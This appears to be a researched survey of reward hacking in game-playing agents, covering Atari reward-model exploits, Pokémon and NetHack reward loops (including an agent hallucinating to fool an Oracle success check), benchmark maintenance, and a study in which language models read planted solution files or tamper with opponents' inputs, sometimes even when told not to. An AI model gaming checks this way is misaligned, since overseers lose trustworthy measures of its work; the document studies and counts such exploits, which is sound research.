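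Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) found in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* that even a reward model from a successful run can mislead a new agent. Their agents first imitated recordings of an expert and then trained on a reward model fitted to as many as 6,800 comparisons, usually with synthetic labels. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents made no progress when trained on comparisons without the recordings.

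The researchers then took the reward model from the best run in each of their nine games, stopped updating it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed. Ibarz and colleagues attribute this to imprecise timing, since the reward models tracked the score better over long stretches of play than over short ones. For example, if opening a door earns points but the reward model already rewards the player for standing in front of it with a key, an agent could collect rewards forever by standing there without opening the door.

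When labelling continued throughout training, the researchers saw only temporary drops in score. An exploit that takes up much of the agent's play also appears in many of the labelled clips, and the new labels train the reward model to give it less reward. This works less well for rare exploits. The labelling schedule provided about 50 comparisons per 100,000 steps at the start of training but only about five at the end. An exploit that took up 1% of play by then would appear in roughly one clip per million steps.

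The fix takes about nine hours of human labeling per game, based on 6,800 labels at the researchers' estimate of 750 an hour. The expert recordings add 12 to 84 minutes. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. A new agent may need new labels, because the old reward model is safe only while someone keeps correcting it.

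The synthetic labels always favoured the clip with more points, so training on them would have rewarded score farming. The experiments show that continued labelling stops an agent from exploiting the reward model, but not that it stops an agent from exploiting the game's score.

In Seaquest, the agents still never learned to surface for oxygen, because the researchers had replaced the end of the game with a small penalty, and the extra time for shooting outweighed it. Comparisons between clips also convey the size of a reward poorly, since a clip worth 10 points loses to one worth 11 just as it loses to one worth 100. The reward model therefore did not capture how much more rescuing divers is worth than shooting enemies. The agents scored about 500 points, compared with 12,400 for the same learning method trained on the real score.

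### What annotators reward by mistake

Agents trained on human labels did worse than those trained on synthetic labels in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, partly because the annotators rewarded the wrong things. In Breakout and Pong, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so the agent sometimes benefited from deliberately missing the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. This resembles the deliberate deaths in Road Runner, except that the incentive came from the annotators rather than the game.

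In Montezuma's Revenge, annotators marked down clips in which the explorer died, although the game does not deduct points for dying, and the agent became passive. Labelling errors of 5% to 10% also hurt the agent more there than in most other games. Annotators liked clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, but this trapped agents in repetitive behaviour. Rewarding similar signs of progress had helped in Enduro, where getting close to a car usually leads to passing it.

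Imitating people first does not rule out exploits either. Dharna and colleagues describe a Minecraft agent that OpenAI pretrained on videos of human play and then trained to obtain items. If a player clicks an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory quickly enough, the item appears without the player making it. The item is unusable, but the reward code counted it, so the agent learned the trick and never made the tools it needed later. An agent pretrained only on the first few minutes of human games, in which people make basic tools properly, did not learn the trick.

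### Why did a Pokémon agent watch the flowers?

A novelty reward is a reward the agent gets for reaching situations it has not seen before. In principle, this prevents the simplest kind of farming, because repeating the same loop brings no further reward. But the reward depends on a rule for deciding when two situations are the same.

Peter Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red, a 1996 Game Boy game in which the player explores a large world, catches creatures and fights with them. Whidden's first reward compared a shrunken copy of each screen with those already stored. If s is the new screen, sᵢ the stored ones and τ a threshold, the agent received a reward when

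minᵢ distance(s, sᵢ) > τ

and the new screen then joined the store. The reward soon got the agent out of its starting room. Once outside, though, it stayed in one part of the first town, where there were animated water, flowers and people walking about. Whidden's account, which Dharna and colleagues print, explains that the combinations of these moving elements kept producing new screens, which were easier to collect than the rewards for walking to the next town.

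If four people can each stand in any of ten places, they alone can produce 10,000 different screens. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after an imagined agent that stops in front of a television because the picture keeps changing.

Whidden fixed it by raising the threshold τ so that the animations no longer made a screen count as new. This took almost no work, but a higher threshold can hide changes that matter, such as the few pixels that may change when the player picks up an item. According to GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym*, the novelty reward broadly succeeded in getting the agent from the first town through a forest and onwards.

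The second version of Whidden's code, in PWhiddy's *PokemonRedExperiments*, rewards new map coordinates instead of new screens. Flowers on the screen cannot trigger this reward, because the player has to move to a new square. However, the software must read the player's position from the game's memory, whereas the first version needed only the picture.

### What happened when the agent was paid for new places

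Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025), including Whidden, tested such a reward in *Playing Pokémon Red via Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent received 0.005 for each new map square in an episode and 2 for each event, such as winning an important battle. It was also rewarded for gaining levels and for healing its Pokémon. The table shows how often agents reached three milestones when the researchers changed the rewards or the starting Pokémon. Brock and Misty are the first two gym leaders, whom the player has to beat in battle.

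| Starting Pokémon and rewards | Heals per episode | Beat Brock | Reached Cerulean City | Beat Misty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squirtle, all rewards | 13 | 99% | 85% | 27% |
| Squirtle, no reward for new squares | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Squirtle, ten times the reward for new squares | 0 | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Squirtle, no healing reward | 1 | 99% | 91% | 7% |
| Bulbasaur, all rewards | 399 | 95% | 0% | 0% |
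| Bulbasaur, no healing reward | 9 | 97% | 26% | 0% |

Without the reward for new squares, the agents hardly left the first town. When that reward was ten times larger, they explored widely but rarely beat Brock. In another test with the larger reward and a fixed episode length, the agent reached Cerulean City but avoided battles and menus, because these took up steps it could use for walking.

The agent learned to farm the healing reward. Bulbasaur has a move that drains an opponent's health, and a wild Pokémon called Zubat has a similar one. The agent fought Zubats in battles that hardly ever ended, losing health and earning a reward each time it regained some. Before Bulbasaur fainted, the agent went to a Pokémon Center, where healing earned another reward. Restoring one Pokémon from zero to full health earned 2.5 points, more than the reward for an event and as much as the reward for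 500 new squares.

The formula rewarded every gain in health but deducted nothing for a loss, the same mistake as in the bicycle simulation. A potential-based bonus would subtract the loss, so draining and healing would roughly cancel out. Pleines and colleagues did not test this. Removing the healing reward stopped the loop, but the Squirtle agents then beat Misty less often. They no longer visited Pokémon Centers, which also set where the player restarts after a defeat, so each defeat sent them back to the first town.

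### How a language model's preferences became a reward

NetHack's score has led agents to camp on the early levels and kill monsters. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) replaced or supplemented the score with a reward based on the preferences of a language model, Llama 2. NetHack displays a short message, such as "The door opens," on 10% to 20% of its screens. The researchers showed Llama 2 pairs of messages from an earlier agent's games and asked which message in each pair suggested more progress, if either did. They then fitted a reward model to its answers with the same kind of formula that Christiano and colleagues used for people's choices.

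The agent's reward for a message m was

r(m) / N³ if r(m) is at least ε, and otherwise 0

Here r(m) is the reward model's value for the message, N counts how often the message has appeared in the episode, and ε is a threshold at the median value, which removes the less promising half. Dividing by N³ makes repetition almost worthless. If N is 1 the first time, the second appearance earns an eighth as much as the first and the third a twenty-seventh. Even endless repetition adds only about 20% to the value of the first appearance. When the researchers left out the count, the agent got stuck in loops, trying to use armour and weapons that its action set did not let it use.

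Agents trained only on this reward achieved a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself. They also used one score exploit less often. NetHack players start with a pet, and killing it earns points. It also stops the pet from killing monsters that the player could have killed for points. Agents trained on the score killed their pet in 99.4% of games, while those trained on the language model's preferences did so in 33.4%, although the second figure varied widely between runs. This protection depends on the instructions given to the language model, because when the researchers told Llama 2 to prefer agents that engage in combat, the resulting reward model favoured attacking the pet.

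### Hallucinating the Oracle

The new exploit appeared in a task that required the agent to find the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down in the dungeon. No earlier method had made real progress on this task without human demonstrations. Klissarov and colleagues combined the language model's reward with a reward of 50 for standing next to the Oracle. The agent succeeded in about 30% of games (Dharna and colleagues give 40%), even though it almost never left the first level.

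Instead, the agent waited, sometimes for thousands of turns, until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed the mold and ate it. While a character hallucinates, NetHack displays monsters as randomly chosen other creatures. The agent then approached a monster without attacking it and tried to survive until the monster happened to look like the Oracle. The success check used only what appeared on the screen, so it marked the task complete.

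The flaw was in this check, which is part of the research software, not in the language model's reward. NetHack itself worked as intended, just as an Atari game can run correctly while the software that reads its score returns a wrong number. An agent trained only on the reward for finding the Oracle did not discover the trick, probably because it never survived long enough. Adding the language model's reward made the agent play well enough to reach the flaw. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition" because the two rewards produced the exploit only in combination.

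The repaired check counted a success only when the agent was not hallucinating. The agent could still solve the task, but less often. The repair added one condition, but someone first had to watch the agent play and notice what was wrong.

Rewording the instructions to Llama 2, while keeping nearly the same meaning, also made the agent go down and look for the real Oracle. But nobody could have predicted from the two versions which one would lead to the exploit, so rewording is not a dependable fix.

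### Rewards from models that look at the screen

Most games do not describe events in text, so researchers have turned to vision-language models, which take images and text as input. (Using a language model to write a reward formula, as in Gran Turismo, is a different approach.) An early example, MineCLIP, learned from Minecraft videos to measure how well the screen matches a description such as "collect wood". *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) warns that similarity rewards of this kind are often noisy and inconsistent, and that their accuracy depends heavily on how the task is worded. Agents could also farm these rewards in a new way, since a screen full of trees may match the description even if the player has collected no wood.

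*VLM-AR3L* (2026) combines an absolute reward with a relative one, weighted equally by default. It found that the choice of vision-language model matters. Phi-3.5 was strong at interpreting Minecraft, while MiniCPM-o 2.6 was competitive on more structured tasks, such as football and opening a drawer. Using a model to produce rewards saves researchers from writing a reward for every task, but the agent can pick up any bias in the model.

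Schmid and Frosio (2026), in *VLMs for Videogame Data Annotation*, found that vision-language models still often struggle to answer basic questions about racing games, and saw similar behaviour in other genres. Combining the outputs of several queries or improving the instructions can improve accuracy. The length and resolution of the image sequences affect answer quality and the computation required.

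In *Training a Conditioned Video Game Agent on a VLM Annotated Dataset*, the same researchers used a vision-language model to add rewards to recorded play and trained an agent on the recordings alone. The agent therefore cannot use trial and error in the game to find screens that the model scores incorrectly. But it also gets no new labels for situations that the recordings do not cover, and a lack of new labels led to the endless rallies in Pong.

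## What have benchmark maintainers changed, and what have they left alone?

The maintainers of the Atari benchmark have repeatedly changed how agents connect to the games, but they haven't changed how the games award points or removed the bugs on the original cartridges. Organisers of other benchmarks have replaced a game's score with their own reward. More recently, researchers have used agents to find bugs in unfinished games, and have planted exploits to count how often agents use them.

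### One game, several versions

The ALE has turned on sticky actions by default since June 2015. Many researchers never used that default because they ran the games through OpenAI's Gym, which had its own copy of the ALE. According to the Farama Foundation, Gym's v0 of each game repeated the previous action 25% of the time and varied the frame skip at random. v4 kept the random frame skip but turned off sticky actions. A variant called NoFrameskip returned every frame, so researchers could add their own frame skip.

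OpenAI's copy of the ALE lagged behind the official one, and version 0.7.0 of the official ALE replaced it in September 2021. The announcement, also titled *The Arcade Learning Environment*, introduced v5 of each game, meant to follow the recommendations of Machado and colleagues. It also reported that the release fixed lapses in determinism that had affected about 20% of the supported games.

In February 2022, five months after the first v5 settings were released, the maintainers cut the frame skip from five to four and replaced the full set of 18 actions with a reduced set, to match what most researchers had done since the deep Q-network. They kept the name v5, although Gym's rule required a new version number for every change. An older Farama Foundation page still lists the original values.

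The change also affects how far ahead an agent looks. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward loses half its value in 69 decisions, which take 5.7 seconds at a frame skip of five and 4.6 seconds at four.

The table gives the defaults, with episode lengths as Gymnasium, Gym's successor, applies them. At 60 frames a second, 108,000 frames last 30 minutes.

| Environment | Chance of repeating an action | Frames per decision | Actions | Does a lost life end a training episode? | Longest episode |
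|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | 25% | 2, 3 or 4 at random | Reduced set | No | 108,000 frames |
| v4 | 0% | 2, 3 or 4 at random | Reduced set | No | 108,000 frames |
| NoFrameskip-v4 | 0% | 1 | Reduced set | No | 108,000 frames |
| NoFrameskip-v4 with CleanRL or Stable Baselines3 | 0% | 4 | Reduced set | Yes | 108,000 frames |
| v5, September 2021 | 25% | 5 | All 18 | No | 108,000 frames |
| v5 since February 2022 | 25% | 4 | Reduced set | No | 108,000 frames |

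CleanRL and Stable Baselines3 are popular collections of learning algorithms. Pablo Samuel Castro complains in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that by default they end an episode when the agent loses a life, while Gymnasium and another collection, Dopamine, do not. In Road Runner, an agent therefore has less reason to die on purpose under CleanRL's defaults than under Gymnasium's, even with the same learning algorithm.

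In September 2022, version 0.8.0 of the ALE added built-in options for two common practices, limiting rewards and ending an episode when a life is lost. It also began to distinguish termination, when the game is over, from truncation, when something cuts the episode short. A learning algorithm can still count estimated future points after a truncation, but not after a termination. The Farama Foundation describes the lost-life option in 0.8.0 as truncation, and the one in its newer tool for running many games at once as termination. If an algorithm treats the two differently, only termination removes the points after a deliberate death from its learning target.

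### How much do the settings matter?

Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, trained five public implementations of the PPO algorithm on 56 Atari games. Three reached superhuman scores in half of their trials, and the other two in less than 15%. Even the best three differed significantly in nine games.

A bug report by rajdeepsh, *Atari environments do not default to 108K frames (27K steps) per episode*, traces part of this disagreement to the time limit. One of the three programs let games run past 108,000 frames. Once all three had the same limit, the differences disappeared in three of the nine games, but the differences in the other six remained unexplained.

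The older settings are still widely used. In 2025, the ALE's maintainers cut the registered environments from 960 to 210 and kept two for each game: v5, which follows the recommended practice, and NoFrameskip-v4, which was the most popular. SLM Lab's *Changelog* notes that most benchmarks, including those of CleanRL and Stable Baselines3, use v4 without sticky actions. EnvPool follows NoFrameskip-v4 by default. Hundal and colleagues' 2025 comparison also used v4, and the game-playing programs that Codex wrote in 2026 ran without sticky actions.

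Researchers have a practical reason to keep using v4. Those who switch to v5 can no longer compare new scores with a decade of published v4 results, and sticky actions may lower their scores. But a paper that reports only the game and the algorithm leaves out settings that can determine whether an exploit works.

### Has the ALE ever fixed a score exploit?

The ALE's release notes from version 0.5.0 to 0.12.0, which came out in May 2026, list no change that removes a way of scoring from a game. Apart from the corrections to lives and game-over signals, the fixes mostly concern the software around the games. One corrected a bug that lasted from September 2024 to February 2025, when paddle movements had zero strength for people who used the ALE's C++ code directly because a function was missing. Another corrected a bug that, until May 2026, could give agents with continuous joystick control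 the wrong action when they moved down and to the left.

Ecosyste.ms' *openai/atari-py issues and pull requests*, which covers OpenAI's copy of the ALE, lists a proposed "score-wrap" fix for Kaboom and a report of a bug at the maximum score in Asterix. Both titles suggest faults in the score reader. The Asterix report came from a user called marintoro, presumably Marin Toromanoff, whose group later described score rollover in that game. A third entry proposes a patch to the Road Runner cartridge file "to get correct one", which seems meant to replace a bad copy rather than to stop agents from dying deliberately. All three entries are closed, but that does not show whether OpenAI adopted the changes.

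Version 0.7.0 made it harder to distribute a patched game. Its import tools accept a cartridge file only if its checksum, a short code computed from the whole file, is on an official list. Changing a single instruction in Q*bert would change the checksum, so the tools would reject the file. The maintainers wanted every laboratory to use identical games. The North American and European editions of a game, for example, can look different on screen because the regions used different television standards.

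The same release added the function that writes to the console's memory, and its notes suggest using it to alter how a game works. A researcher can therefore patch a game while it runs, but the ALE offers no official patched versions.

### Should anyone patch the games?

Machado and colleagues value Atari games because people with no stake in the research wrote them. A maintainer who removed bugs or rebalanced points would have to decide which ways of scoring are legitimate. Several of the ALE's developers also publish agents that compete on it. Even a well-meant correction could help one kind of agent more than another. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, removing the treasure room curse would help search methods that get stuck there but not agents that never reach it.

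Castro argues that benchmarks should ideally come from outside reinforcement learning to avoid faulty reward functions, citing OpenAI's post on CoastRunners. That example counts against this argument, because CoastRunners was a commercial game whose designers had no interest in reinforcement learning, and the agent still found a faulty reward in it. Using games from outside the field keeps researchers from tailoring a game to their own algorithm, but it does not make the score a good measure of play.

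Maintainers have also changed how the games are controlled. Sticky actions make the controls less reliable than on a real console. In Pong and Breakout, a player could turn the paddle by any amount, but the ALE originally reduced this to left, right and no movement. If such changes are acceptable for the sake of a better test, then leaving the cartridges alone is a choice rather than a rule the benchmark has always followed.

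The case for patching exploits is that researchers already filter them, but inconsistently. In Montezuma's Revenge alone, three groups each used a different filter, which makes their scores hard to compare even when the agents played the same cartridge.

The maintainers could release a patched game alongside the original under a separate name, as they did with v5, and researchers could report both scores. This would work best for clear bugs that add huge numbers of points, such as the endless pyramid in Q*bert. It would not work for Kangaroo, where punching monkeys is a normal part of the game, so any "correction" would be a new scoring rule. Most farming in Atari games also relies on normal play, so patches would correct a few extreme scores but leave most farming in place.

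### Contests that chose their own measure

In its 2018 contest on three Sonic the Hedgehog games, OpenAI rewarded agents for moving right instead of using the games' own points. Crossing a whole level earned a reward of 9,000, with a bonus of up to 1,000 for finishing quickly. Moving left subtracted whatever moving right had added, so an agent could not increase its total by running back and forth.

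Some levels require the player to turn back, which this reward discourages. OpenAI therefore rewarded its own baseline agents only for progress beyond the furthest point they had reached. This also prevents agents from earning more reward by repeating a stretch of the level. However, agents can still exploit bugs in the game, and one learned to slip through walls to keep moving right.

The organisers of the 2021 NetHack challenge ranked entries by how often the agent completed the game and kept the game's median score as a tiebreaker. No agent completed the game, so the median score decided the ranking.

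A median gives little weight to rare exploits. The Freiburg group's record-breaking Q*bert network exploited the game's bug in only 8 of 30 plays, so the bug would not have lifted its median into the hundreds of thousands. But ranking by median does not discourage an exploit that works nearly every time. Agents could raise their score in a typical game of NetHack, and so their ranking, by staying on the early levels and killing monsters.

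### Agents that look for bugs

An agent that finds a bug before a game's release is useful because the studio can still fix it. Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues tested this idea at Electronic Arts in *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Studios often use scripted characters to test games, but these characters follow a map of walkable routes and never try routes missing from it.

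The researchers built small test levels and trained PPO agents to reach a series of goals. An agent earned a reward for moving towards a goal and lost the same amount for moving away. In one level, a wall had no collision mesh, the invisible shape that stops a character from walking through an object. A scripted character went round the wall, but the trained agents learned to walk through it.

Another level contained five places where a character would get stuck. The researchers marked where each agent was when its time ran out, and the marks clustered in all five places. Together, the agents made about 10,000 decisions a second, each lasting three frames. The researchers equate this to 3,000 human players, but the comparison covers only the number of inputs and not the ability to notice a problem.

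Although the researchers knew where the faults were, they had to inspect the maps of agents' positions to see them. Rewarding an agent for reaching goals also leads it, once trained, only to bugs that help it reach them. It might miss a hole in a wall if going through doesn't help, although agents early in training wander more widely and could find it.

Language models can describe what went wrong. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (Maniar and Banatt, 2026), a November study from the game company Riot Games, describes an agent that plays Dogwood, a role-playing game. Dogwood is unpublished, so the models cannot have read a walkthrough. The agent acts through commands such as "talk to this character" and files a report when something differs from what it expected.

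To measure the agent's accuracy, they took 48 quests or groups of quests and made two versions of each, one with a planted bug and one without. Of these bugs, 37 broke the game's mechanics or progress, and 11 were design problems, such as misleading directions. The agent could not see the game's code. A separate model, GPT-6.1 Sol, checked every report against the code and a list of the planted bugs.

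| Model playing the game | Planted bugs found, out of 48 | Reports confirmed | Unplanned bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 91.7% | 3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 26 | 95.9% | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 98.5% | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 31 | 89.3% | 10 |

The best two models found about 65% of the planted bugs, and most reports were correct. The ranking is less certain, because Astra and Argon had 45 minutes per trial while the other two had 30, and because GPT-6.1 Sol judged its own reports. The agent also found bugs that nobody had planted, which is perhaps the most convincing result.

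These agents had instructions to complete quests and report problems, not to maximize their score, so the study does not show how well they would find a scoring loop like the one in CoastRunners. A studio could use an agent trained on the score to find the loop and a language model to explain why it looks wrong.

### Planting exploits to count them

With most exploits, someone has to watch an agent play and decide whether its behaviour counts. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, avoid this by putting known exploits into a game and letting software detect their use. For each exploit they define a function

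h(observation, action) = 1 if the action uses the exploit, and otherwise 0

The researchers applied the method to 21 text-based games, including Wordle and Battleship, and tested 12 language models. Besides making normal moves, a model could browse a simulated file system where they had hidden the exploits. Each model played five runs of every game. A run was three games in a row, and the model remembered the earlier ones. The run counted as exploited if the model used an exploit at least once.

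| Planted exploit | Number of games | Average share of runs exploited | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file containing the solution | 13 | 12.7% | 0% to 56.3% |
| A bug in the game's visible source code | 5 | 34.8% | 8% to 50% |
| A file revealing the opponent's instructions | 8 | 17.5% | 0% to 60% |
| A file that can change what the opponent reads | 8 | 3.8% | 0% to 31.4% |

The rate averaged 17.2% across the four types, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Small differences between models mean little. The source-code bug appears in five games, so each model had about 25 runs with it, and the gap between 28% and 40% is only three runs.

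In separate experiments with five of the models, exploits generally became more common as the games became harder, for example when Wordle allowed fewer guesses. Explicitly forbidding exploits made them less common but did not eliminate them. In ten-game runs of Wordle, a model that had read the solution file once almost always read it again.

The detector applies its definition of an exploit exactly, but that definition can be too broad. It counts opening the solution file as an exploit even if the model was only browsing and didn't use the answer. The detector also misses any exploit the researchers did not plant.

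Roth and colleagues also report how often the models won without using an exploit, as a measure of honest ability. This figure has the same weakness as discarding affected plays in Montezuma's Revenge, but it may be biased in the opposite direction. If models use exploits mainly in games they would otherwise lose, excluding those games overstates how well they play without exploits.

Atari games already contain known exploits, so nobody would need to plant any. The ALE gives access to the console's memory, so a maintainer could write a detector for each exploit. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, a player who is still in the treasure room after a minute has almost certainly triggered the curse. The ALE could report this alongside the number of lives, and researchers could publish both the score and the share of plays that used the exploit. The game itself would not change, and laboratories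 would no longer need their own filters for the bugs that have detectors.
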